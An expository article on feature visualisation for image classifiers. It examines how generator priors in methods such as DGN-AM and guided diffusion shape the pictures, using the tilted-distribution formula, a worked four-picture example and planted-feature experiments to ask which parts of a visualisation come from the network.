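# Telling the network from the generator in prior-based feature visualisations

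## How image generators are used to visualise a network

A neural network that classifies images processes a grid of pixel values through a series of layers and outputs a score for each class. Training sets the weights in those layers, and nobody specifies what any single part should respond to. Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding out what a part responds to. The researcher picks a part of the network and produces an image that excites it strongly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea to neuroscience in the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation.

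An artificial network's response is a formula, so a computer can work out how each pixel affects it. Experimenters can therefore build an image that strongly activates the network from scratch, as well as test existing pictures. Images built this way tend to look like noise, so many methods add a second network, an image generator, which keeps the result close to a photograph. Both networks then shape the picture, and it takes some work to separate their contributions.

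### From a unit's score to an image

The explained network is the network under study, and a unit is the part of it the researcher wants to visualise. The unit's score, s(x), is a single number that measures how strongly the unit responds to image x. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill, lists the usual choices of unit. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, the unit can be one filter at one position (a neuron), one filter at every position (a channel) or the output for a class.

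Even for a class output, researchers must choose between maximising its raw value and maximising its probability. The network computes a raw value for each class, then converts these values into probabilities that sum to one. Maximising the probability often works badly, because the search can raise it by suppressing the other classes without adding any features of the chosen class. Maximising the raw value may produce an image that doesn't show what is particular to the chosen class. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of two African antelopes, where an image that maximises "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too.

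Activation maximisation is the search for an image with a high score. It starts from random pixels, x₀, and repeats one step:

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = x₍ₜ₎ + ε · ∂s(x₍ₜ₎)/∂x₍ₜ₎

The last factor, the gradient, has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, or 154,587 entries for a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels. Each entry gives the rate at which the score would rise if that colour value increased. Backpropagation computes the gradient, as it does when training a network, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The researcher chooses the step size ε, a small number, by trial. The search stops after a set number of steps or when the score is high enough.

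Without further constraints, this search produces meaningless images. The survey's example uses CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier trained to recognise 1,000 classes from about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The search started from a random image and changed it to increase the "bell pepper" output. CaffeNet classified the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like fine-grained coloured noise. A similar search that starts from a photograph of a school bus can produce an image that looks almost unchanged but that the network labels "ostrich".

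Part of the reason is that there are so many possible images, nearly all of which show nothing recognisable, and the search adjusts each pixel separately. Olah and colleagues also point to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values. These layers send back gradients with a checkerboard pattern, which the search adds to the image. The researchers say they do not fully understand the effect.

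One merit of the noise image is that almost everything in it comes from the explained network and the random start, though choices about how to run the search also affect it. Olah and colleagues searched over frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of pixels, which changes the direction of steepest ascent. They could not say for certain whether this only speeds up the search or also steers it towards smoother pictures.

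### Remedies from weak to strong

To get readable pictures, the researcher has to use a prior, which is anything that favours some images over others for reasons unrelated to the unit. Olah and colleagues order the priors in use from weak to strong, starting with the unconstrained search.

Frequency penalties lower the objective when neighbouring pixels differ a lot, or blur the image slightly at each step. They suppress noise, but also real edges. Transformation robustness requires an image to keep exciting the unit after small random changes. For most pictures in the Distill article, each of 2,560 steps shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. This removes patterns that work only at one exact alignment.

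These remedies repair an image locally. A picture of a bell pepper made with them may have plausible shiny green skin but show several pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. The survey raises the question of whether the network learned the shape of a whole pepper or only the local parts that help it classify.

Learned priors are further along the range. They use a generator, a network that has learned from real images how to produce similar ones, and limit the search to images the generator can produce. Olah and colleagues say these visualisations are the most photographic they know of, but warn that it becomes "unclear what came from the model being visualized and what came from the prior".

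At the far end, the researcher picks out the photographs in a dataset that excite the unit most, instead of synthesising an image. These photographs are realistic, but they don't show which part of the scene mattered. If a unit responds to a bird on a branch, either the bird or the branch may be responsible. The Distill article's main argument for synthesis is that it separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. However, the same article notes that a search under a strong learned prior starts to resemble a search over the dataset. To that extent, a better generator reduces this advantage of synthesis.

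Weak priors also shape the picture. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximising s(x) − λR(x), where R is any penalty and λ its weight, finds the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as a prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)), even if nobody intended one. A picture made under a smoothness penalty will be smooth, so its smoothness is weak evidence about the unit. A generator, unlike a blur, can also add content such as a lawn.

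### The deep generator network method

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM), the model for later methods. By default, the explained network is CaffeNet, whose last three layers are called fc6, fc7 and fc8. Layer fc6 condenses the whole image into 4,096 numbers, and fc8 holds the 1,000 class outputs.

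Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained the generator to rebuild a photograph from the fc6 numbers that CaffeNet computes for it. Training rewarded the generator for matching the original's pixels and its features, as measured by a fixed comparison network (CaffeNet up to an earlier layer, pool5). It also rewarded images that another network, the discriminator, could not distinguish from real photographs. This training is useful for visualisation because the finished generator, G, can turn any list of 4,096 numbers, called a latent code and written y, into an image with the general look of a photograph.

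The search then adjusts the code and leaves the pixels to the generator. It begins with a random code. G turns the code into an image G(y), the explained network Φ processes the image, and the chosen unit h gives its score, Φ_h(G(y)). Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit to the pixels and on through the generator to the code, which moves a small step uphill before the cycle repeats. The weights of both networks stay fixed throughout. In symbols, the search looks for

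ŷ = arg max over y of [ Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

The second term penalises codes with a large norm, and a small weight, λ = 0.005, worked best. Nguyen and colleagues also limited each of the code's 4,096 values. They ran validation photographs through CaffeNet, measured the standard deviation of each fc6 value, and clipped the corresponding code value to between 0 and three standard deviations. They describe the clipping as a primitive prior on codes and report that it improved the pictures substantially.

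To set λ, the number of steps and the step size, they tried random combinations and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image excited its unit and how recognisable it was. Choosing settings by eye therefore favoured certain images for reasons independent of the unit, so by the definition above, this selection is as much a part of the prior as the generator is.

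Nguyen and colleagues show that the generator's construction matters by visualising CaffeNet with generators that rebuild images from different CaffeNet layers. Generators that start from the convolutional layers conv3 and conv5 typically gave repeated fragments, while those that start from fc6 and fc7 gave coherent objects. They explain that each value in a convolutional code controls a small patch, so nothing coordinates the patches, whereas a value in fc6 draws on the whole image. If so, the single, centred object in a DGN-AM picture is partly due to the choice of code. They nevertheless take the pictures as evidence that CaffeNet's output units capture global structure, and support this interpretation with control experiments on networks trained on altered images.

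In the default set-up, the prior also depends on the network being explained, because CaffeNet's features define the code. The pictures were somewhat worse when the explained network was GoogLeNet, and worse still when it was the 50-layer ResNet, which resembles CaffeNet less. The ResNet's top five guesses include the right class 93.3% of the time, so its poorer pictures hardly mean that it learned less. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it is mismatched with the generator, or that gradients degrade as they pass through a deeper network. Either way, one cannot compare two networks by their DGN-AM pictures.

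DGN-AM has another habit. Different random starts tend to end in the same composition, for instance a close-up of one cardoon, a thistle-like plant, against a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, tackled this by adding noise at each step and by learning which codes are typical, where DGN-AM had only a length penalty and clipping. One of their versions updates the code like this:

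y₍ₜ₊₁₎ = y₍ₜ₎ + ε₁ · (R(y₍ₜ₎) − y₍ₜ₎) + ε₂ · ∂ log P(class | G(y₍ₜ₎))/∂y₍ₜ₎ + noise

R is a network trained to remove noise from codes, so R(y) − y points from the current code towards a more typical one. The ε₁ term, which comes from the prior, moves the code in that direction, and the ε₂ term moves it towards codes that activate the unit more strongly.

This formula separates the two sources only within a single step. Each step starts from a code that both sources shaped in earlier steps. The unit's own term also passes through G, so the unit can only cause changes that the generator can produce.

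### Guiding a diffusion model

More recent methods use diffusion models, which are generators that have learned to remove noise from images. To make a new image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and takes a little of it away at each of many steps. Guidance inserts the explained network into this process. In the method of Zhou and colleagues, called EnergyDPS, the diffusion model looks at the current noisy image xᵢ and estimates the clean image x̂₀ that it will lead to. The explained network scores that estimate. The diffusion model takes its ordinary step, to x′₍ᵢ₋₁₎, and the method then adds a push in the direction that raises the score:

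x₍ᵢ₋₁₎ = x′₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + ζᵢ · β · ∇ s(x̂₀)

The gradient is taken with respect to the noisy image xᵢ, and ζᵢ is a step size. The guidance strength β sets the unit's weight relative to the prior. At β = 0, the explained network has no influence, and the result is an ordinary sample from the diffusion model. For β > 0, the method aims to sample from a reweighted (or "tilted") version of the diffusion model's distribution, in which high-scoring images become more common as β grows.

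*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses a different method for the same purpose. Its form of diffusion has no randomness after the initial noise, so the finished image is a fixed function of that noise and the text input that conditions the model. The method can therefore backpropagate a neuron's activation through the entire denoising process and adjust both inputs. To find a sensible starting text for a neuron visualisation, it uses a vision-language model to list the objects in the training photographs that excite the neuron most. The diffusion model draws each object, and the search starts from the one that scores highest. The starting point therefore depends partly on the dataset, which is at the far end of the range of priors.

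The newest methods vary the arrangement further. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) trains a small network to arrange image codes by how strongly the images excite the target, instead of running a separate search for each image. It then shifts the code of an existing picture towards the high-activation end and uses a diffusion model to draw the result. Because the target's activations shape the prior, the prior and the score are harder to separate from the outset. Plain gradient ascent is also still in use. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies it to features inside diffusion models, with extra penalties and a starting image already steered towards the feature.

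The units being visualised have changed along with the generators. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cat faces, fox faces and the bodies of cars. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to recover these directions. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, it learns to reconstruct a layer's activations through a much wider middle layer, under a penalty that keeps most of the middle layer inactive for any given input. Each element of the middle layer corresponds to a direction in the original activations, called a sparse autoencoder feature. The feature's strength for an image is again a single number, so it can serve as s(x) in all the formulas above.

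These features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but they do not always match a concept exactly. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes features in vision models that seem to detect a concept but fail to respond to parts of it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that visual coherence among the images that activate a feature most strongly does not show that the feature influences what the model does.

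Sparse autoencoder features also come without names, so a misleading picture is harder to catch than it would be for a named output such as "bell pepper", where anyone would notice a picture of a bicycle. Zhou and colleagues visualised 100 random features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Four people rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO, an activation-maximisation method, and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text. Activation was broadly similar across the three methods. The ratings show a real gain in legibility, but they cannot show that the legible content came from the feature, because a generator that tends to produce certain content regardless of the feature would also produce images with something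 in common.

### Unlikely images and impossible ones

A prior can make some images less likely than others to appear in a visualisation, or it can rule them out altogether. The difference affects what a researcher can do about it.

DGN-AM combines a penalty with hard limits on the search. The penalty λ‖y‖ discourages long codes, but a strong enough response from the unit can outweigh it. No response can override the clipping or make G produce an image outside its range. A code has 4,096 values and an image has 154,587, so the images that G can produce form a thin sheet in the space of all images, and the search never leaves it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the DGN-AM prior similarly, as a generator that ideally can produce only realistic images, combined with a simple Gaussian preference among codes.

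The same distinction appears in the mathematics of guided diffusion. Zhou and colleagues require that any set of images with probability zero under the prior keep probability zero after guidance. Raising β can make a rare image common, but it can't give such a set a positive probability, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Augustin and colleagues state the limit in practical terms, saying that their method can find any problematic case the diffusion model can generate.

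If a feature is missing from a picture because the prior disfavours it, stronger guidance may bring it out. If the generator cannot draw the feature, changing the guidance will not help, and the search returns the best substitute the generator can draw. For example, DGN-AM draws the faces of people and animals poorly, so a unit that responds to faces may get a picture without a convincing face. CaffeNet's bell pepper unit also responds to the noise that the network classifies as a bell pepper, which a generator that makes only natural-looking images will never show. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which may miss evidence that matters to the model but does not look natural.

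### A lawn mower on grass

The introduction to the DGN-AM paper gives the example of a unit that is excited by a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. One cannot tell from the photograph alone whether the grass contributed. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised an image from scratch for the lawn-mower unit, and it also contains grass. They think this lets one be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to that context.

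The inference depends on the search being able to put the mower on gravel as easily as on grass. Their generator learned from ImageNet photographs. If the mowers in those photographs mostly stand on lawns, codes that yield a mower will tend to yield a lawn too, and grass will appear even when it adds nothing to the score. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who all co-wrote the DGN-AM paper, warned that a powerful prior raises the risk of misleading pictures for this reason.

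Some units do respond to surroundings, so the grass may not come from the generator. Augustin and colleagues used a diffusion model to edit a photograph of a fiddler crab, varying the activation of a neuron that matters for that class. Raising the activation made the sandy background more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand, with little change to the crab. The same diffusion model drew both versions, so the contrast between them points to the neuron. The survey describes a case from image captioning. Pictures synthesised to elicit the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" showed branches but no birds, and when the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network's caption still included one.

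In both cases, the visualisation could be compared with another image, either a second picture with the score pushed the other way or an edited photograph. A single picture of a mower on a lawn allows no such comparison. The grass may be there because it raises the unit's score or because this generator tends to put mowers on lawns, and the picture would look the same either way. To tell which, one would need to know whether the grass would still have appeared if it had made no difference to the score.

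## What it means for part of a picture to come from the network

Determining whether the grass would have appeared anyway requires comparing frequencies in two collections of pictures: the ones the generator makes on its own, and the ones it makes when the unit's score influences the result. If mowers stand on lawns equally often in both, the grass does not come from the unit. Zhou and colleagues define the second collection precisely, and a formula for the network's share follows from that definition.

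### The distribution closest to the prior

Let p(x) be the probability of image x under the prior alone. This is the prior-only baseline. Let q(x) be its probability once the unit's score counts too. A useful q has to meet two demands that conflict. Its images should excite the unit, and they should stay close to what the prior produces, because that keeps them readable. Zhou and colleagues express the first demand as a required average: the mean score of images drawn from q must reach some level m. For the second they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

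KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x)/p(x) )

The sum runs over all images, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if q and p are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if any image has positive probability under q but zero probability under p.

The task is to find, among all distributions with an average score of at least m, the one with the smallest divergence from p. If the prior's own average already reaches m, the answer is p itself. Otherwise it is the tilted distribution:

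q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β takes the value that brings the average score to exactly m.

The proof is short. Take any rival distribution r that also meets the requirement. Splitting the logarithm in its divergence from p gives

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + β · (average score under r) − log Z

The average score under r is at least m, so the last two terms sum to at least βm − log Z, which equals KL(q‖p), as substituting q for r shows. The remaining term, KL(r‖q), is positive unless r and q are the same, so every rival is farther from the prior than q.

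The average score under q increases with the guidance strength β, at a rate equal to the score's variance under q. Each attainable level m above the prior's average therefore has one matching β, and bisection can find it.

Instead of requiring a high average score, one could require every image to score above a threshold, which is roughly what a search for the most exciting photographs in a dataset does. The distribution closest to the prior p is then p restricted to the images above the threshold, with their relative frequencies unchanged. Zhou and colleagues prove that, at the same average score, this cut-off distribution is never closer to the prior than the tilted one. They checked this on an artificial prior made of four clusters of points in a plane. With the average score set to 6, the cut-off distribution differed from the prior by 0.42 and the tilted one by 0.31, on a scale from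 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

### The network's share as a ratio

Dividing q by p and taking the logarithm gives

log( q(x)/p(x) ) = βs(x) − log Z

The left side measures how much more often image x appears with the unit's influence than without it. The right side contains the score and two constants, and depends on p only through Z, which is the same for every image. In this sense, the ratio q/p is the network's contribution to an image, while q, which is how often a viewer sees the image, mixes that contribution with the prior's.

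Z depends on all the other images the prior can produce, so the ratio for one image changes when those images change. Comparing two images cancels Z, so the unit's influence multiplies the odds of image a against image b by exp(β(s(a) − s(b))), regardless of the rest of the distribution.

Nguyen and colleagues used an earlier version of the same idea in their work on Plug & Play Generative Networks. They wrote the probability of an image given a class as proportional to p(x) · P(class | x), and called this a product of experts. The first factor is higher for images that look real, and the second for images that belong to the class. This is the tilted distribution with s(x) = log P(class | x) and β = 1. Z is then the overall probability of the class, and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. They found that giving the two factors separate weights worked better, which in effect means choosing β.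 Text-to-image generation relies on a similar ratio. *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* (2024) describes standard text guidance as multiplying the model's distribution by a power of a "guidance factor", the probability of an image code with the prompt divided by its probability without it.

The ratio requires a prior p that doesn't depend on the unit, and some methods don't have one. DGN-AM's generator assigns no probabilities to its images. Nguyen and colleagues say that it has no natural sampling procedure, so a prior-only baseline also requires deciding which codes to draw. Zhao and Wang's prior is shaped by activations, so the baseline already includes part of the network's contribution, and the comparison would understate that contribution.

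### Four pictures

An invented example shows how far q and q/p can diverge. Suppose a generator can draw only four pictures: a dog on grass, grass alone, a dog on a white background and a pattern of stripes. The unit's score is 2 for either picture of a dog, 0 for grass alone and 4 for stripes. The grass under the dog doesn't affect the score. The numbers below are for β = 1.

| Picture | Prior p | Score s | p · exp(s) | Tilted q | Ratio q/p |
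|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 0.50 | 2 | 3.69 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Grass alone | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Dog on white | 0.15 | 2 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Stripes | 0.05 | 4 | 2.73 | 0.35 | 6.97 |

The fourth column adds up to Z, about 7.83. The average score rises from 1.5 under the prior to 2.62 under q.

The unit's influence has made stripes seven times as common in samples from q and the dog on grass slightly rarer. But stripes still make up only a third of the samples, and the dog on grass is the most common picture, so someone who looks through the samples may conclude that the unit detects dogs on lawns.

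The unit can respond to dogs even when the ratio is below one. At β = 0.5, dog pictures are 12% more common than under the prior, and they fall below their prior level at β = 1 only because stripes make up so much of the total. Comparing pairs of pictures is steadier and shows the dog's effect clearly. At β = 1, the unit's influence multiplies the odds of a dog on grass against grass alone by exp(2), or about 7.4.

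The grass under the dog does not come from the network. It appears in 77% of the prior's dog pictures (0.50 out of 0.65) and in 77% of those in q. The share is the same for every value of β because the two dog pictures have the same score, so their probabilities change by the same factor. Any other rule that reweights images by score alone, such as a score threshold, would also leave the share at 77%. The method keeps the grass because removing it would move the distribution further from the prior without raising the average score. For example, a mixture of 69% dogs on white and 31% stripes has the same average score as q, 2.62, but its divergence from the prior is 1.62, against 0.56 for q.

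Suppose the generator cannot draw stripes, so their prior probability is zero. At every β the samples then consist of dogs and grass, and as β grows they become dogs only, 77% of them on lawns. The pictures look convincing and are consistent with one another, but they omit the pattern that excites the unit most. If the prior instead gave stripes one chance in a million, they would become more common than dogs on grass once β passed about 6.6.

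### The grass under the lawn mower

We can use the example to quantify the DGN-AM paper's argument that grass in a synthesised mower picture is evidence that the unit attends to grass. Suppose the prior has mowers instead of dogs, in the same proportions, so that 77% of its mower pictures have grass. With β = 1, the share of mower pictures in q that have grass is 77% if grass doesn't affect the score and 90% if it adds 1 to the score.

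One sampled picture with grass is therefore only 1.17 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. Someone who thought the two equally probable beforehand should move from 50% to 54% in favour of the unit responding to grass. Four pictures add little more evidence, since the expected number with grass is 3.1 under the first hypothesis and 3.6 under the second. With a hundred mower pictures, the share with grass would vary by about four percentage points by chance, so a gap of 13 points would stand out. But detecting that gap requires knowing the 77% figure, which comes from looking at what the generator does with mowers on its own.

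DGN-AM searches for a single best image rather than sampling. In this example, the most probable mower picture has grass under both hypotheses, so seeing it should not make anyone favour one hypothesis over the other. The picture has grass even if a lawn subtracts 1 from the score, because the prior favours lawns by enough to outweigh the loss.

The argument is stronger when the unit's score dominates the search, as it may in DGN-AM, where the penalty on codes has a small weight. Above a β of about 1.2, a lawn that subtracts 1 from the score disappears from the best picture. If the search could have produced a mower on gravel, grass in the result is then evidence that grass at least does not lower the score. But if grass has no effect on the score, the two pictures tie and the prior decides between them at any β. In a real network an exact tie is unlikely, and a strong enough search would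 pick up even a tiny advantage for grass. The picture would still not show whether the advantage was large or negligible.

Comparing the visualisation with the generator's unguided output can also mislead. Suppose mowers make up 1% of a generator's pictures, 77% of them on grass, while only 20% of its other pictures contain grass. Strong guidance towards a mower unit that does not respond to grass will fill the samples with mowers, and the share of pictures with grass will rise from about 21% to nearly 77%. The unit has made grass more common only by making mowers more common. Comparing guided pictures of mowers with unguided pictures of mowers isolates the unit's effect on grass, because the object is the same in both.

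### One best image or many samples

In the four-picture example, the most probable picture is the dog on grass when β is below about 1.15 and the stripes when β is above it. The distribution changes little around this value. Between β = 1.1 and β = 1.2, the share of stripes rises from 40% to 45% and that of dogs on grass falls from 44% to 41%. But a reader who sees only the most probable picture gets unrelated accounts of the same unit on either side of this value, and a researcher who sets the strength of guidance by eye may choose between them without knowing it.

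The most probable image can also be unlike nearly all the others. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, although almost every actual run has about sixty. Zhou and colleagues make the same point with a high-dimensional Gaussian. Its density peaks at the centre, but its samples lie in a thin shell far away. In 4,096 dimensions, the number in a DGN-AM code, their upper bound on the probability that a sample falls within even half the shell's radius is about 10⁻²⁵⁰. We therefore learn little about typical images from a search that stops near the peak.

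Real visualisations provide some evidence of this. Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM's pictures of cardoons with photographs of cardoons from the training set. The synthetic pictures looked like the nine photographs that activated the unit most, and had similarly little variety. Photographs chosen at random from the class varied much more. The researchers' Plug & Play method came closer to that variety. Its best-performing version added almost no noise, so random sampling alone does not explain the improvement.

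Zhou and colleagues report a related case in DINOv3. They generated pictures for one feature at increasing levels of activation. At low levels, the pictures had green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a visible ball. At high levels, there was always a prominent tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the high-activation pictures would call it a ball feature and miss the court. However, this is only one feature, chosen as an illustration, and the way the generator tends to render tennis scenes probably contributes to the courts.

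Drawing exactly from q with a diffusion model requires knowing the ratio between the noisy versions of q and p at every noise level, and this ratio generally can't be computed. The push that EnergyDPS adds at each step is only a substitute for it. Zhou and colleagues also switch the guidance off at any step where the score exceeds a preset cap, to keep extreme activations from dominating. Real samples therefore follow the tilted distribution only approximately, and βs(x) − log Z describes the ideal case.

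Even in the ideal case, one cannot take a finished image and assign some of its pixels to the network and the rest to the prior. The formula log q(x) = log p(x) + βs(x) − log Z does split into a prior part and a network part, but each is a single number for the whole image. A patch of green may raise the score when there is a mower above it and do nothing otherwise, and the prior likewise judges the patch by what surrounds it. At the best image, the split fails in a particularly clear way. For a smooth p and an image at an ordinary peak, no small change to any pixel increases log q, so the two gradients cancel:

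∂ log p(x)/∂x = −β · ∂s(x)/∂x

At every pixel, the prior and the unit pull equally hard in opposite directions, so the pixel cannot be attributed to one more than the other. With a generator, changing one number in the code also changes many pixels at once. One can instead attribute a property that some images have and others lack, such as grass under the mower, by comparing how often it occurs with and without the unit's influence.

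### Natural images as the reference

The discussion so far treats the prior's share as something to subtract, but one can object that it belongs in the picture. Zhou and colleagues argue that natural images are the right reference because people can recognise what they contain and because the network under study was itself built to represent them. On this view, a visualisation describes how a feature reshapes the distribution of natural images, and the prior supplies the terms of the description. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) similarly describes the aim of such methods as producing images that represent stages of the network "*in terms of* a set of natural images".

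Activation maximisation without an explicit prior still assumes one. As Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey, it amounts to assuming that all images are equally likely. In the four-picture example, equal prior probabilities would give the stripes 78% of the samples at β = 1. Over all possible pixel patterns, the same assumption gives the colourful noise that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper. Assuming equal probabilities is also a choice of reference, and few people would call it neutral.

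The objection is right if the pictures are read as samples of the natural images that excite a unit. If 77% of real dog photographs have grass in them, then an accurate sample of the natural dog photographs that excite a unit should have grass in 77% of cases, and removing it would make the sample less accurate. But it is a mistake to read the same sample as a list of what raises the score. The objection also applies only to a generator whose output matches natural images. A diffusion model approximates that distribution, and anything it adds beyond it comes from the generator alone. Zhou and colleagues criticise hand-made penalties for mixing the score with the designer's preferences. The same algebra applies to a learned prior, so hand-made penalties and learned priors differ in how well they match the reference one wants.

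Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural-looking evidence, and the stripes are an example. A researcher who wants to know which everyday scenes excite the unit may reasonably leave them out. But one who wants to know what could make the network fail needs to see them, and a prior that excludes them hides the most important fact about the unit. The choice of reference thus depends on the purpose. Zhou and colleagues allow for other references in fields where raw data are unreadable. In seismic imaging, for example, they would define the prior over reconstructed maps of underground wave speed instead of the recorded waves.

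### Three questions that a test can answer

"Does this come from the network?" can mean several things, and the experiments on feature visualisation do not all test the same one.

It can mean that the picture depends on the network's learned weights. To test this, a researcher keeps the prior and replaces s with the score from a network whose weights are random or were trained on other data. If the pictures stay the same, what the network learned did not produce them. If they change, some of the picture depends on the weights, but not necessarily all of it. For example, random weights would presumably remove the mower, and the lawn would disappear too, whether or not the unit had ever responded to grass.

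It can also mean that the part does not depend on the generator. To test this, the researcher keeps the unit and changes p. If only 23% of the second generator's dogs were on grass, the share in the example would fall from 77% to 23%, which would show that the lawn came from the generator. The unit would still change the odds of stripes against dogs by a factor of exp(2β). Zhou and colleagues tried a second generator and state that explanations hold relative to the chosen prior. Content that stays the same after the change may not come from the unit, since two generators trained on similar photographs will have many tendencies in common.

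Finally, it can mean that the picture describes how the unit behaves on natural images. This is usually what people want to know, judging by the claims that *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) collects from the literature, including that feature visualisation "helps us answer what the network detects". A picture can depend on the weights and look the same under every generator but still fail to describe that behaviour, if the unit responds to synthetic images for reasons that play no part in its response to photographs.

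The answers can differ for a single picture. Suppose the lawn-mower unit ignores grass, but its visualisation shows a mower on a lawn. The picture depends on the network's weights, because another unit would not have produced a mower, while the lawn depends on the generator. The whole picture is still a fair guide to the photographs that excite the unit, since most photographed mowers stand on grass.

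## Networks trained on altered images

In a planted-feature test, a researcher trains a network on images with a known peculiarity, visualises a unit that learned it, and checks whether the peculiarity appears in the picture. The researcher therefore knows in advance what the unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues ran the first direct test of this kind for a generator-based method in 2016, in the paper that introduced DGN-AM. They wanted to find out whether their pictures showed what activates the neurons or what the prior makes likely.

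### Shuffled, recoloured and blurred classes

They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes instead of the usual 1,000. Half were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half were altered versions of the same classes, with a different alteration for each network. For the first network, they cut every image into quarters and rearranged the quarters at random. For the second, they permuted the colour channels, turning red, green and blue into blue, red and green. For the third, they applied a Gaussian blur with a radius of 3. They then visualised output units from both halves of each network with their usual generator, which was trained on unaltered photographs.

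The pictures resembled the training images. Units for ordinary classes often produced whole objects with realistic colours and sharp detail. Units for altered classes produced cut-up objects in the first network, permuted colours in the second and washed-out detail in the third. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the pictures closely reflect what the neurons learned, and that the prior is not the only source of their structure, colour and sharpness.

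The comparison is a good one because the ordinary cardoon and the blurred cardoon are two outputs of the same network, visualised with the same generator. Apart from random starts, any difference between their pictures has to come from the two scores. The generator was not trained on shuffled or recoloured images, yet it could produce them when they raised the score, so its output is not limited to realistic photographs.

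The test reveals less about the ordinary half of each network. A unit that responds more strongly to shuffled objects yields a shuffled picture, so the score can override the generator's defaults. But the whole objects in ordinary pictures, like the grass under the mower, may be only the generator's default. Checking this would require a unit trained to respond equally to any arrangement, for instance on a class that mixes whole and shuffled images. If that unit's pictures also showed whole objects, wholeness in an ordinary picture would be weak evidence about the unit. Nguyen and colleagues cite their result as evidence that the global structure in their ordinary pictures does not come from the prior, but this experiment alone cannot establish that.

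The planted features were also unusually easy to find. Each one covered the whole image and appeared in every training image of its class. The 2,000-class design also required the network to use them, since an ordinary cardoon and a blurred one differ only in the blur. Ordinary training doesn't require a lawn-mower unit to respond to grass in the same way. The generator may also produce lawns by default, which it would not do with scrambled birds. A planted-feature test for grass would train one network on mowers that stand on lawns and another on mowers against varied backgrounds, then compare how much grass appears in the two networks' visualisations.

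Nguyen and colleagues judged all this by eye. They describe what the pictures often show but give no counts, although each network had 1,000 altered units. They argue that nobody can rigorously measure how interpretable an image is, which may be true, but recognising shuffled quarters is much simpler. Raters who did not know which half of the network a picture came from could have done it, and a computer could have checked the colours. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* still relied on qualitative evaluation in 2026, citing the lack of an accepted metric in the field, and calibrated its method on the first 30 channels and the first 30 sparse autoencoder features to keep inspection by hand feasible.

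### Units that have no typical view

Some DGN-AM pictures show only part of an object or show it off-centre. Many dog units, for example, yield patches of fur instead of a dog on four legs, and the school bus may be off to one side. Either the method fails for these units or they don't respond more strongly to a standard view. To find out which, Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with such pictures and split each in two, putting the canonical images (a whole bus with wheels and windows, a terrier standing on its feet) in a new class. They enlarged each half to about 1,300 images by adding varied copies (data augmentation), then trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes.

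Units trained on canonical images now gave canonical pictures, while those trained on the remaining images gave pictures much like the earlier, untidy ones. This partly fills the gap in the main experiment, because if the generator turned every indifferent unit's picture into a standard view, the untidy classes would have looked tidy from the start.

Canonical images had made up only 2% of the school-bus class, 3% of tabby cats, 4% of Irish terriers, 6% of hartebeests and 18% of cups. The share was higher in classes whose pictures did look canonical: 49% for the brambling (a finch), 39% for beacons, 31% for table lamps, 29% for lipsticks and 19% for joysticks. The explanation fits most of these figures, but cups and joysticks fall on opposite sides despite differing by only one percentage point. The sample is also small, and the researchers picked its ten classes for how their pictures looked.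 In a class of about 1,300 images, 2% is only 26 photographs, so the canonical school-bus unit, trained on roughly fifty variations of each, may have learned those particular buses rather than a general view of a bus.

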